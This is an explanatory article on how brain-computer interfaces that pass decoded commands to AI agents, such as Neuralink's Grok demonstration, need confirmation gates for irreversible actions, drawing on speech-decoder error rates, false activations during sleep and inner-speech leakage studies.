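# Confirming irreversible agent actions when commands are decoded from brain signals

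## From a brain signal to an action that cannot be undone

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into text, selections or movements of a device. Researchers have developed BCIs mainly for people who cannot speak, type or use a mouse because of paralysis. By late 2026 a BCI could also pass a user's request to an AI agent, a system that carries out a request in several steps using software tools or a robot. Some of those steps, such as a bank transfer, cannot be undone. The software that interprets the brain signals sometimes gets the words wrong, or picks up words that the user never meant as a request. The system therefore needs a way to check with the user before it acts, even if the user cannot speak or move.

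*Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, published a video of such a link between implant and agent on 29 October 2026. The user was a participant in VOICE, the company's clinical trial for people who have lost their speech. He inwardly said "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and an agent running on Musk's AI model Grok carried it out on a computer. *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, identifies him as Kenneth and says he has had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles) for seven years. Grok took over his screen and opened YouTube.

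Neuralink's engineers built this prototype, along with seven other features, in a 72-hour session at Kenneth's home. The evidence that it works is one successful test on one patient. *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok* (Гоменюк, 2026) mentions the test but gives no count of attempts or failures. Neuralink calls it an early demonstration of how people might work with AI through a BCI, according to *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* (Губайловский).

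Before that session, Kenneth had to press a button to start decoding his speech and press it again to stop. The engineers replaced the button with a detector that continuously monitors the implant's signals for an intention to speak. Decoding now starts when the detector finds one and stops when the speech ends. This helps because every press is a burden for someone with severe paralysis. But pressing the button also let Kenneth indicate, separately from the speech signal, that he wanted his next words decoded. The detector has to infer this from the same brain activity that carries the words.

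In Antipov's account, the software recognises the brain activity, converts it into a command and passes the request to Grok, which can then act by itself. Neither Гоменюк nor 凤凰网 mentions a step at which Kenneth sees the decoded task and approves it. This is only weak evidence that no such step exists, because news reports leave out a great deal. A confirmation step would also have been mostly an inconvenience for opening YouTube. The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026), published in September, describes an earlier speech demonstration in which the participant started the system, thought the phrase and confirmed the action. The paper identifies him as Kenneth Shock, whereas Quintet's *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (2026) names the man in what appears to be the same video as Terry.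 The confirmation in that demonstration preceded a spoken sentence rather than an agent's action, and it may have been only the second press of the button.

Other features from the October session came with some kind of check. When Kenneth ordered a coffee and telephoned his wife, the listener could ask him to repeat anything that made no sense. When he dictated text on his phone, the keyboard offered likely alternatives for words the software had got wrong. Going by the published accounts, there is no such check between decoding a command and the agent acting on it.

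### How the signal becomes an action

The process begins with electrodes, whose position largely determines how much detail the system receives. Electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) need no surgery, but the skull and skin blur together the activity of very large numbers of neurons. A surgeon can get a sharper signal by laying a sheet of electrodes on the surface of the brain. *Think before you 'speak'* (Avila, 2021) describes how researchers in San Francisco used this method with a paralysed man known as Bravo1, recording activity from his cortex, the brain's outer layer, while he attempted words and sentences. Doctors can also thread electrodes through a blood vessel until they lie next to the brain's movement areas, which avoids opening the skull but leaves fewer places to record from. Electrodes inside the cortex give the most detailed signals because they can pick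 up individual neurons firing. Neuralink's implant works this way.

A decoder is a model that maps recorded brain activity to a command, word or movement. To train one, researchers ask the user to attempt known movements or sentences and fit the model to the patterns that accompany them. For cursor control, the decoder uses movement-related signals from the motor cortex, as in Telepathy, the earlier Neuralink product that Contrary Research describes. For speech, according to ForkLog, Neuralink's software decodes phonemes, the smallest distinctive units of language, and combines them into words, which a computer can speak in the patient's original voice. The decoder has learned only certain patterns tied to speech or device control, so it is far from reading thoughts in general.

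Antipov loosely describes what Kenneth did in the October video as both attempted speech and inner speech. Attempted speech means trying to speak aloud, even if the attempt fails, while inner speech means only imagining the words. The distinction matters because people imagine many words they do not want to send.

Speech decoders usually rely on a language model to choose the most plausible words for a run of uncertain phonemes, which makes them accurate enough to use. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, used a speech implant independently for two years, though its accuracy was lower in daily life than in tests. But because the language model chooses plausible words, a wrongly decoded sentence tends to read normally, with nothing in the text to reveal the mistake.

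Suppose a paralysed woman who can no longer speak or use her hands has a speech implant and an agent that can read her email and pay bills from her bank account. She inwardly says a phrase that switches the agent on, then "Pay the electricity bill." The electrodes record activity in her cortex, and the decoder turns it into text for the agent. The agent finds the invoice in her inbox, logs in to the bank, fills in the payee and the amount, and submits the payment. With a BCI that decodes movement, she might instead select "Pay" from a menu, and the agent would take over from there.

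An agent that takes commands decoded from brain signals works from the decoded request. It cannot tell whether the signal was strong or faint unless the designers pass on something more, such as the decoder's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. The link is therefore narrower than Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink, insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) suggests with its headline that Neuralink connected the human brain to Grok.

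Researchers at the University of California, Davis, have built a decoder that produces a voice directly, with no detectable delay, and in Neurotech Reports they compare their older text-based system to text messaging. The delay in a text-based system is a defect in conversation, but it is useful with an agent because the system can show the user a complete sentence before the agent acts.

### Why an agent changes the risk

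Until recently the typical implant user moved a cursor. The field is now shifting towards speech, according to The Verge's *Did Neuralink make the wrong bet?*, and agents are a further step. As 凤凰网 describes it, a cursor user has to supply dozens or hundreds of low-level movements (a little to the left, click) to complete a task, watching throughout, while an agent user supplies one sentence and the AI works out the steps. The number of electrodes and the speed of decoding limit how much a user can transmit, so an agent that turns one sentence into a long series of operations lets the user do much more with each sentence.

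It also multiplies the effect of each mistake. When a cursor drifts, the user sees it and steers back. A slip while filling in a bank form leaves the wrong payee on the screen, but no money moves until the user presses "Pay".

Suppose, for illustration, that the decoder gets the payee wrong one time in 20, and that a user watching the screen misses one in ten of those errors. If the user pays with a cursor, one payment in 200 goes to the wrong payee. If an agent receives the payee from the same decoder and pays immediately, one in 20 does. The decoder's error rate is the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the user's chance to spot the error.

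The agent still has advantages. Any of a hundred cursor movements can go wrong, and making them all is tiring enough that some users will give up on the task. An agent that can see the woman's invoices may also notice that a decoded request makes no sense, such as a payment to a company she has never dealt with. Its designers can have it fill in the form, show it to her and wait before paying, but every such pause requires some of the effort that the agent was meant to save her.

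Frank Willett, a neuroscientist who works on speech BCIs, wrote in slides for a September 2025 hearing of Germany's national ethics council (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2025) that BCI designers must take care to ensure the user's agency, meaning control over what the system does in their name. He called this a solvable engineering problem, and he may well be right. But he was writing about BCIs for communication, a year before Neuralink showed one connected to an agent. A solution that is good enough for speech may not be good enough for payments, because a speaker can usually explain an embarrassing stray sentence to whoever heard it.

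### Four ways to go wrong

Whether the system has made an error depends on what the user meant. A deliberate command is brain activity that the user wants the system to transmit immediately as a request for that particular action. This definition deliberately excludes three cases. If the woman is worrying about her electricity bill, she does not want the system to transmit anything. If she is planning what to ask the agent this evening, she does not want it to act yet. If she uses her implant to tell her sister "I have to pay the electricity bill", she wants her words transmitted immediately, but as conversation.

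In each of these cases she is in the idle state, which is any period when the user is not trying to give a command. The name is a little misleading, since an idle user may be talking, reading or arguing.

Neuralink's speech detector only separates speech from rest, so it cannot tell that the remark to the sister was not meant for the agent. That distinction depends on "Hey Neuralink", an unlock phrase, which is a phrase the user says inwardly to switch on decoding or an agent. Researchers had already tested an imagined unlock phrase with an implant in 2025. Even a perfect unlock phrase shows only that the user wants the agent's attention, not that the decoder got the task right.

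A false activation is a command that the system issues while the user is in the idle state. The woman reads a reminder from the electricity company, sounds out "pay this bill today" in her head, and the agent pays it.

A wrong command occurs when the user means to give one command but the decoder produces another. For example, a user who wants her audiobook to continue says "Play the rest", and the decoder outputs "Pay the rent".

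A missed command is a deliberate command that the system failed to register. For example, the system might miss a user's command to pay her rent on the day it is due, and her landlord charges a late fee. Usually the harm is smaller and she simply repeats the command, but a missed "stop" is serious.

In the remaining error, the agent misreads a request that was decoded correctly. It receives "Pay the electricity bill" word for word, but her inbox holds two electricity bills, one of which she is disputing, and the agent pays both. An earlier Neuralink user, Brad Smith, had Grok help write his replies on X. Futurism relayed a related concern, that this blurred the line between what Smith intended to say and what Grok suggested. The neurologist Eran Klein described it as a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

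The distinctions matter for the design of a gate, a check that a decoded command must pass before the agent carries it out. If the screen shows "Pay the rent", the woman can see that the decoder got her command wrong. If it shows "Pay the electricity bill", the command is correct, and she can't see that the agent has misread it unless the screen also shows which bills the agent is about to pay. A false activation may come while she is looking elsewhere, so her failure to object is weak evidence that she intended the command. A stricter gate against false activations will generally also block more of her deliberate commands.

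### Degrees of irreversibility

An irreversible action is one whose effects the user cannot undo, or can undo only with great difficulty or expense. Because that difficulty and expense vary, irreversibility is a matter of degree.

| Action | What the user can still do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a message | Edit or delete it | Nothing, if nobody has seen it |
| Sending a message | Recall it briefly in some apps, otherwise send a correction | The recipient has read it |
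| Paying a bill | Cancel before the bank executes the payment, afterwards ask for the money back | Delay, fees, possibly the loss of the whole sum |
| Deleting a file | Restore it from a bin or backup, while one exists | Permanent loss |
| Moving a robot arm near a person | Stop the arm, if there is time | An injury |

The robot arm is a realistic case. Teslarati reports that Neuralink's CONVOY study tests whether people can use the company's implant to control assistive devices such as a robotic arm. An arm that brings a hot drink to its user's mouth moves within centimetres of the face, and there may be only a fraction of a second to correct a mistake.

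Whether an action can be undone depends only partly on its type. An overpayment to the electricity company will probably come back as credit on the next bill, while the same sum sent to a fraudster is likely lost. Deleting a photograph matters little if a copy exists elsewhere. An agent that looks only at the name of the operation ("transfer", "delete") will therefore mistake many reversible actions for irreversible ones, and vice versa.

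How hard it is to undo something also depends on who has to do it. For most people, getting a mistaken payment back means an irritating phone call. The woman with the implant would have to make that call through the decoder that caused the mistake, or find someone to make it for her.

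## How often decoders get it wrong

The best-documented speech implant decodes more than 99% of words correctly when its user repeats sentences that researchers give him. When he says what he likes at home, it gets a little over half of his sentences exactly right at the first attempt. Both figures come from the same study, and they are compatible because the first counts words and the second counts whole sentences. Neither measures how often the decoder produces a sentence when he is not trying to speak, which may matter more for an agent with access to a bank account.

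### Three measures of error

Researchers usually score speech decoders by their word error rate. They show the user a sentence, the user tries to say it, and a program finds the smallest number of single-word changes that would turn the decoder's output into the original. Dividing by the length of the original gives the rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of words the decoder replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the original. Word accuracy is 100% minus this rate. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, add up the errors over a whole session before dividing, so a few very short sentences cannot sway the result.

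Suppose the woman with the implant tries to say "Pay Anna fifty pounds for the shopping" and the decoder outputs "Pay Anna fifteen pounds for shopping". It has replaced one word and dropped another, so the word error rate is two in seven, or 29%. Both errors count the same, although the missing "the" does no harm and the wrong number leaves Anna 35 pounds short.

For menus, on-screen keyboards and small sets of fixed commands, researchers report selection accuracy, the share of selections that match what the user wanted. Accuracy depends heavily on the number of options. A decoder that guesses at random is right half the time with two options and one time in 36 with a grid of 36 characters.

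False activations need to be counted separately, as the number per hour of idle time. This rate can't be calculated from a word error rate, because an idle user is trying to say nothing, which makes N zero and the word error rate undefined. A decoder with a word error rate of 1% might produce a stray sentence every ten minutes or none in a month. Selection accuracy also leaves out false activations during idle time, since it covers only the moments when the user was selecting something. It can't be converted into a word error rate either, because the language model between the signal and the sentence corrects some errors and introduces others, depending on the surrounding words.

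### Speech implants in tests

Test results have improved quickly. According to 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, a team at Stanford University reported a word error rate of 23.8% in 2023 for a participant with ALS who spoke at 62 words a minute. The team's decoder could choose from 125,000 words, roughly what unrestricted conversation requires.

Vocabulary size greatly affects accuracy. Casey Harrell's implant reached 99.6% word accuracy on its first day with a 50-word vocabulary, as his research team at UC Davis reported in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024). On the second day the team raised the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and accuracy fell to 90.2% even though the decoder had more training data. With further training, accuracy rose to 97.5% and stayed there beyond eight months. The newest version reaches 99.2%.

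Decoders with small vocabularies can still make frequent errors. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* describes a participant with ALS who operated computer applications with six spoken commands, decoded through electrodes on the surface of the brain. The median accuracy was 90.59%, so about one command in eleven went wrong. The test was harder in other ways, though, because the participant chose when to speak and the researchers did not retrain or recalibrate the decoder for three months.

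On 28 October 2026, Neuralink reported that one participant had reached 75 words a minute in his first week, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and a word error rate of 5.8%, or about one word in 17, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). The company has not said what task he was doing. 江流川 points out that it is also unclear whether 75 words a minute was his average or his peak.

Neuralink's 5.8% is hard to compare with other results because the task wasn't reported. If the participant was copying sentences from a screen, the figure should be compared with Harrell's current results in copying tests, which are several times better in one condition and somewhat better in the other. If he was talking freely, it may be about as good as Harrell's system at home. In Neuralink's favour, Harrell's decoder was still getting nearly 10% of words wrong on its second day with the large vocabulary.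 More data should follow from the VOICE trial, which is planned to include about six people, with safety over 12 months as its main outcome and speech performance as a secondary one.

| Implant and user | Vocabulary | Conditions | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, one person with ALS | 125,000 words | Copying sentences, 62 words a minute | 23.8% word error rate | 江流川 |
| UC Davis, Harrell, first day | 50 words | After 30 minutes of training data | 0.4% word error rate | *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* |
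| UC Davis, Harrell, second day | 125,000 words | After 1.4 more hours of training data | 9.8% word error rate | *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* |
| UC Davis, Harrell, using his voice | 125,000 words | Copying sentences, 31 words a minute | Under 1% word error rate | Card and colleagues |
| UC Davis, Harrell, mouthing silently | 125,000 words | Copying sentences, 50 words a minute | 3.5% word error rate | Card and colleagues |
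| UC Davis, Harrell, at home | 125,000 words | His own sentences, 56 words a minute | 53.3% of sentences right at once | Card and colleagues |
| Neuralink, one participant | 125,000 words | First week, 75 words a minute, task not stated | 5.8% word error rate | 凤凰网 |
| Surface implant, one person with ALS | Six commands | Self-paced, three months without recalibration | 90.59% median accuracy | *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* |

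Every row describes a single person.

### Harrell at home

Harrell, whom Card and colleagues call T15, has four grids of 64 electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls the speech muscles. Before the implant he could type about six words a minute with a head-controlled mouse. From day 281 after surgery, his care partners could start the system without a researcher present. Starting it took them about 20 minutes, and he could then use it for up to 19 hours. By day 678 he had used it for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. He talked to his family with it, wrote emails and kept a full-time job.

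After each sentence, he looked at an on-screen button to rate it "correct", "one word wrong", "mostly correct" or "incorrect". The researchers asked him to be strict, so even "cat" in place of "cats" ruled out "correct".

By these ratings, the decoder got 53.3% of sentences right the first time. Harrell repaired another 12.9% and accepted 26.1% as mostly correct, which leaves 7.7% that were simply wrong. The widely quoted 92% is the sum of the first three figures, so it is a share of sentences that includes those Harrell repaired and those that still contained mistakes. Губайловский writes that accuracy was over 99% in tests and 92% in ordinary life, which wrongly suggests that the share of correct words dropped by seven points.

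The "mostly correct" rating is also fairly generous. Harrell explained in the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that he used it when at least two thirds of a sentence was right. He gave this rating to "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A friend who knows the context can guess what he meant, or ask, but an agent that receives a payment instruction with a third of the words wrong might have nothing to guess from.

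Card and colleagues could not calculate a word error rate for home use because there was no record of what Harrell was trying to say. A rough estimate is 5.7%, the rate that would leave 53.3% of sentences intact if each had his average length of 10.7 words and every word had the same independent chance of error. Errors tend to cluster in a few sentences, so the true word error rate was probably higher. However, most of the home-use period came before the team installed the current decoder, around day 600, and Harrell said the new decoder was clearly better.

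Accuracy also depended on how the participant spoke. At first he tried to speak aloud, producing what sound he could. Over time he switched to mouthing words silently, which tired him less and raised his speed from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. In copying tests, accuracy was above 99% when he used his voice and 96.5% when he did not. The 99% figure therefore applies to a way of speaking he had largely given up at home.

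The research team told the journal's reviewers, in the study's published *Peer Review File*, that he preferred silent speech despite its lower accuracy because it took less effort and he could correct the errors afterwards. If an agent acted on each sentence as soon as it appeared, he could not correct the errors before it acted.

### What it takes to correct a sentence

Correcting errors was slow and often failed. At first, Harrell had to repeat the entire sentence if any word was wrong. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes this as impractical. From day 227, he could choose among the decoder's five most likely sentences. Later, he could also select a single word and pick a replacement from a list. The final version put both options on one screen, with buttons for adding and deleting words and a keyboard he could operate with his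 eyes.

Across the three versions, the average time he spent on a correction rose from 19 seconds to 34 and then to 62, while the share of sentences that ended up fully correct rose from 40% to 41% and then to 59%. Even with the best version, about four sentences in ten still contained an error. He could probably have fixed some of these with more patience, since he was free to stop when a sentence was good enough.

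When Harrell successfully corrected a sentence, he changed an average of 1.33 words out of about ten, according to the *Peer Review File*. He was less likely to correct a sentence if the decoder made errors early in it, and he usually marked such sentences as incorrect without trying to correct them.

Typing a replacement letter by letter worked best, with 76% of sentences fully correct afterwards. Peracha and colleagues recommend the keyboard for passwords and proper nouns, because a language model trained on ordinary text is unlikely to suggest them. This is a problem for payments, because a speech decoder is least equipped to get the payee's name and account number right, and a plausible substitute does the most damage there.

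Very short sentences are another weak point. Harrell told the researchers that the decoder did noticeably worse with three words or fewer, because it had little context to work with. In long sentences, each word benefits from its neighbours, but there are more words to get wrong. The weakness with short sentences is a nuisance in conversation but more serious when controlling an agent, because "yes", "stop" and "cancel that" are all very short.

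### Sentences decoded during sleep

The Harrell study also includes a rare count of false activations from daily life, in a supplementary figure and the correspondence with reviewers. One figure label referred to sentences from periods when Harrell was tired or asleep, and a reviewer asked whether the decoder had produced sentences while he slept. The researchers confirmed in the *Peer Review File* that it had, explaining that the software occasionally detected speech that was not there and decoded it into nonsense.

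The researchers classed Harrell as tired or asleep if the eye tracker had picked up no gaze for two minutes or more. By this rule, the system produced 139,364 "sentences" while he was alert and 3,714 while he was tired or asleep. On 37% of days, it produced at least five of the latter.

The count could be too high because Harrell sometimes moved his chair out of the eye tracker's range and went on talking, and the rule may have classed some of those real sentences as sleep. The count also leaves out every false activation that occurred while he was awake and looking at the screen, such as when he was reading or watching a video, so it could instead be too low.

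The researchers do not report how many hours he slept with the decoder running, so the hourly rate during sleep is unknown. Dividing the count by all 3,801 hours of use gives about one false sentence an hour. He was presumably awake for most of that time, so the rate during sleep must have been considerably higher.

This did little harm in Harrell's case because the nonsense only appeared on a screen beside his bed or desk. An agent probably couldn't interpret most of it either. But a decoder that always outputs real English words will occasionally output a usable instruction, and a sleeping user cannot object to it. Neuralink's automatic speech detector, which replaced Kenneth's button, needs the same measurement before anyone connects it to a bank account.

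### Clicks

A click carries much less information than a sentence, but it is often the last step before something irreversible. Harrell used his system's click decoder with a brain-controlled cursor for about two hours a day. According to Card and colleagues, a simple statistical model estimates every 10 milliseconds whether he is trying to click. The system clicks only if a large enough share of the estimates in a 70-millisecond window favor a click, so a single noisy estimate is not enough.

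Harrell could adjust how many of the seven estimates had to agree for a click to register. The default was about six, but he often lowered it to about five and then mostly left it alone. Lowering it reduces missed clicks but increases false ones. The user is the right person to make that trade-off for ordinary browsing, but may not want the same setting for a button marked "Pay".

There is indirect evidence that unwanted clicks were a problem. On day 565 the team added a feature that pauses the cursor on the participant's personal computer whenever he looks at the separate BCI screen, to prevent stray movements and clicks. For cursor performance in home use, Card and colleagues report calibration time, the time needed to gain control and the speed of reaching targets, but not the number of unintended clicks.

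Harrell used gaze to select nearly all the buttons on the BCI screen. The study gives one error figure for this method, his estimate that he accidentally chose the wrong accuracy rating for less than 1% of sentences. He averaged about 410 sentences a day, so a 1% error rate would mean about four wrong selections a day, even with large buttons that the researchers had designed for gaze selection.

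### Electrodes on the scalp

EEG interfaces are slower and noisier than implants, but far more people could use them. *A Review of Brain-Computer Interface Technologies* (Wang, Jiang and Li, 2025) describes three main designs. In the first, the user imagines moving a hand or foot, which changes the rhythms over the movement areas of the brain. In the second, the user looks at one of several lights flickering at different rates, and that light's rate shows up in the EEG. In the third, the system flashes letters or pictures one after another and detects the P300, a small rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after the item the user is waiting for.

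A P300 speller's error rate depends on how many rounds of flashes the system waits for. A single response is hard to distinguish from background activity, but averaging over many rounds makes it clearer. Jiménez and Rodríguez (2026), in *A Methodological Framework for Explicit Control of the Speed–Accuracy Trade-off*, treat the stopping point as something designers should set according to the task. People tolerate an occasional wrong letter, but a wrong turn in a wheelchair can be dangerous.

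They also criticise the field's favourite summary measure, the information transfer rate, which merges speed and accuracy into bits per minute. With K equally likely options and accuracy P, each selection carries

$$B = \log_2 K + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{K-1}$$

bits. Take a menu with six options. A system that needs ten seconds per selection and is right 95% of the time scores about 13 bits a minute. One that needs five seconds and is right 80% of the time scores about 17. By this measure the system that chooses the wrong option one time in five is the better of the two.

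Jiménez and Rodríguez propose a weighted score instead:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{Gain} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{Conservation}$$

Gain is the share of rounds saved by stopping early, and Conservation is the share of the full accuracy that remains. Designers who care more about accuracy choose a lower α. In tests on recordings from 63 people, α values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 shifted the balance between the two as intended, without any change to the underlying classifier.

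Even the most cautious of these settings is too lax for a payment. Suppose that stopping after five rounds instead of 20 reduces accuracy from 95% to 76%. Gain is then 0.75 and Conservation 0.8, so with α at 0.25 the score is 0.79, compared with 0.75 for waiting for all 20 rounds. Stopping early scores higher even though its error rate is almost five times as high, and waiting would score higher only if α were below about 0.21. The principle is still useful, since the same speller could be set to require more flashes for "Pay" than for the letter P.

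In the recordings from all 63 people, every round contained a target the person was supposed to be watching for. Such data can show how often a speller picks the wrong item, but not what it does when the user looks away.

### Why tests flatter

Most tests with a cue also reveal little about false activations, in which the decoder detects a command when the user attempted none. In a copying task, the researchers put a sentence on the screen and the user tries to say it. The researchers know that speech is coming, roughly when it will start and what it should contain. The decoder only has to work out the words, so the test mainly reveals wrong commands, and a false activation has almost no opportunity to occur. The six-command study matters despite its modest accuracy because its participant could issue commands at will and the decoder had to detect them without a cue.

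Cued tests are also short, and the user is usually rested and paying attention. Harrell's accuracy at home varied with fatigue, speaking speed, sentence length and topic. In a separate session, the researchers recorded him awake, sleepy and asleep, and the strength of the signal changed significantly with his alertness.

The brain activity that accompanies a given word also drifts slowly from day to day, so a decoder fitted on Monday may work less well on Thursday. Harrell's overall pattern stayed recognisable for more than 18 months, but the speech decoder still needed continual adjustment. It learned a small correction for each new day and kept retraining in the background on recent sentences. On day 412 the team fixed a major bug in this process, and accuracy at home improved immediately. The cursor needed explicit recalibration every day, at first for about 17 minutes in total and later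 for nine.

Tests run soon after calibration tend to make a decoder look more accurate than it is in ordinary use. Likewise, a safety threshold that blocked nearly all false activations last week may not do so today.

Harrell's ratings helped keep the decoder accurate, because the team trained it on sentences he had confirmed. They warned him that marking wrong sentences as correct could make the decoder worse. An agent that acted without asking would remove this feedback, unless the designers found another way to learn which commands had been decoded correctly.

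### The arithmetic of a whole day

A detector that runs all day has many chances to be wrong. If it checks for a command eight times a second and the user wears it for 16 hours, it makes 8 × 3,600 × 16 = 460,800 decisions. Even if only 0.01% of them are false positives, the system will issue about 46 false activations a day. Eight checks a second is a modest assumption, since Harrell's speech decoder produces an output 12.5 times a second and his click decoder 100 times.

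The share of commands that are false depends on how often the user gives deliberate ones. If the woman gives 50 deliberate commands a day and the detector catches 45 of them, the agent receives 45 real commands and 46 false ones. Slightly more than half of the commands it receives are false, even though the detector is right in 99.99% of idle moments. Reducing false activations to one a day would require a false-positive rate of about two in a million.

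The calculation treats every decision as a separate event, but in practice decisions often share data. A detector that decides eight times a second will often use the whole of the last second each time, so successive decisions share seven eighths of their data. A brief burst of noise then stays in the data for eight decisions in a row. If false positives always came in runs of eight, the 46 would amount to about six separate incidents a day. Designers can handle these runs by ignoring further detections for a second or two after each command. Without this pause, the agent might receive the same payment instruction eight times.

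Overlap also weakens the obvious safeguard of requiring several positive decisions in a row. If the decisions were independent, requiring three would reduce false activations to about one in 6,000 years. But if false positives came in runs of eight, all six incidents a day would still pass this check. Real detectors fall between these extremes, and determining where requires recordings of real idle time.

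If false activations occur at random, a developer needs about three full days of idle recording with no false activations to be 95% confident that the rate is below one a day. For a 16-hour day, that is 48 hours in which the user reads, talks, eats and dozes with the detector running and gives no commands. Harrell's two years at home must contain many times that amount, but the researchers had no record of what he intended at each moment, so they couldn't reliably identify the idle hours.

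## Separating speech the user means to send from inner speech

Reading, listening to the radio, counting days or mentally rehearsing an argument can produce activity in the part of the brain that speech implants record from. This activity closely resembles what happens there when the user tries to speak.

The best evidence comes from *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025), which studied four people with electrodes in their motor cortex. Three could still make sounds, but strangers could not understand them: T12, a 68-year-old woman with ALS; T16, a 52-year-old woman who had had a brainstem stroke; and Casey Harrell. The fourth, T17, a 33-year-old man with ALS, depended on a ventilator and could move only his eyes.

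### A shared code

The researchers began with seven short words, including "ban", "though" and "were". Participants tried to say the words aloud, mouthed them, heard a recording of them and read them silently. They also imagined moving their mouths to say the words, hearing themselves say them, and hearing someone else say them.

Random guessing would have picked the right word 14.3% of the time. In three of the four participants, the classifier did better than that for all seven activities using signals from electrodes in the lowest part of the speech motor area. For T12, it identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined as movements. For T16, it did better with words she listened to (92.1%) than with words she tried to say (80.0%).

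Kunz and colleagues found that a given word produced much the same pattern of brain activity whether the person attempted, imagined, heard or read it, though the pattern was weaker when the person was not trying to speak. In T12, the patterns for imagined words differed from one another about half as much as those for attempted words. A decoder trained on attempted speech may therefore pick up inner speech too. It would pick up very little if the brain used different patterns for inner speech, as motor cortex does when someone prepares to reach for a cup without yet moving.

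A decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded imagined sentences better than chance in all three people tested. For participant T12, it produced far more words than the sentences contained, many of them duplicates.

### Imagined sentences in real time

The shared code is also useful, because it lets people communicate by inner speech alone. T12, Harrell and T16 imagined sentences that the researchers showed them, and the decoded words appeared on a screen as they did so. The team trained each decoder on up to an hour of inner speech, together with older recordings of attempted speech.

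With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate was 24% for T12, 14% for Harrell and 33% for T16. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which the team tried only with Harrell and T16, it ranged from 26% to 54%. The rates for the larger vocabulary come from three sessions of 15, 29 and 25 sentences. Even the 26% rate is far worse than Harrell's results with attempted speech.

All three nevertheless preferred inner speech because it took less effort and they liked how it looked to others. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* explains that attempted speech requires users to breathe in as if they were talking, and that many need several breaths for a single word. The magazine also reports that participants could communicate at 120 to 150 words a minute, but Kunz and colleagues say only that inner speech might make normal speaking speed possible.

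Users therefore have good reason to want the kind of speech that is hardest to tell apart from thinking.

### When private thoughts reach the decoder

Imagining a sentence on request may not produce the same brain activity as thinking to oneself. To test this, the researchers gave participants tasks that tend to make people talk in their heads, without mentioning inner speech.

In one task, T12 saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, and had to remember them for a few seconds before moving a joystick in those directions. Most people would silently repeat "up, right, up". Classifiers using only signals from her speech electrodes during the wait could distinguish the direction in each of the three positions better than chance.

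The signal might have come from planning the hand movement, so the team added two controls. One used a single arrow, which required the same kind of movement but hardly any memorising. In the other, T12 had to remember and draw a shape made of three lines, which is easier to picture than to put into words. The classifiers found no signal in either. When the researchers then told her which strategy to use, the signal was stronger if she remembered the arrows as words than if she pictured them. Classifiers trained on her attempts to say the direction words also worked on brain activity from the waiting period. In T16 the effect was weaker and appeared only after the cue to move.

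Harrell and T16 also counted shapes of a particular kind and colour in a crowded grid, where the correct count was between 10 and 20. The researchers ran the recordings through an inner-speech decoder that could output only the numbers from 1 to 20 and had no information about their usual order. The decoded numbers still tended to rise as the count went on. With the ordinary large-vocabulary language model, the decoder missed most of the counting but still produced an average of 2.0 number words per count for T16 and 0.45 for Harrell, compared with almost none when they imagined ordinary sentences.

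Finally, the researchers asked Harrell and T16 to think about things such as a favourite film quote or their morning routine, or to clear their minds. Prompts about words, such as the quote, yielded an average of 22.3 decoded words for Harrell and 9.3 for T16. The output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase, and the researchers could not decode complete, intelligible sentences. They did not publish the output, partly because they could not tell whether it reflected what the two were thinking.

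Frank Willett, the study's senior author, told Goldman (2025), in *Study of promising speech-enabling interface offers hope for restoring communication*, that leaked inner speech would probably come out garbled with current technology, which is fairly reassuring for privacy. But if the decoder sends commands to an agent, a decoded sentence that matches nothing the user thought can still do harm if the agent can act on it. When Harrell and T16 tried to clear their minds, the decoder still produced about five words each time.

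*BrainWhisperer* (2026), which presents a newer speech decoder, notes that users can disrupt decoding without extra technology by counting in their heads or keeping up an inner monologue. This might help someone keep a secret from a researcher, but it is a poor way to keep an agent idle because the user would have to do it all day, and counting was one of the activities that produced output in the experiments above.

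### The motor-intent dimension

If attempted and inner speech differed only in the strength of their neural activity, a gate would struggle to tell them apart. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* reports that speech motor areas become more active the louder a person's inner speech seems to them, so loud inner speech could look like a weak attempt to speak.

Kunz and colleagues found a second difference between attempted and imagined speech. Each grid of 64 electrodes gives 128 measurements, two per electrode, so the activity for a word is a point in a 128-dimensional space. The seven imagined words form a smaller cluster than the seven attempted words, with roughly the same arrangement but a different centre.

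The line joining the two centres is what the researchers call the motor-intent dimension. If $c_A$ is the average of all the attempted words and $c_I$ the average of all the imagined ones, its direction is

$$v = \frac{c_A - c_I}{\lVert c_A - c_I \rVert}$$

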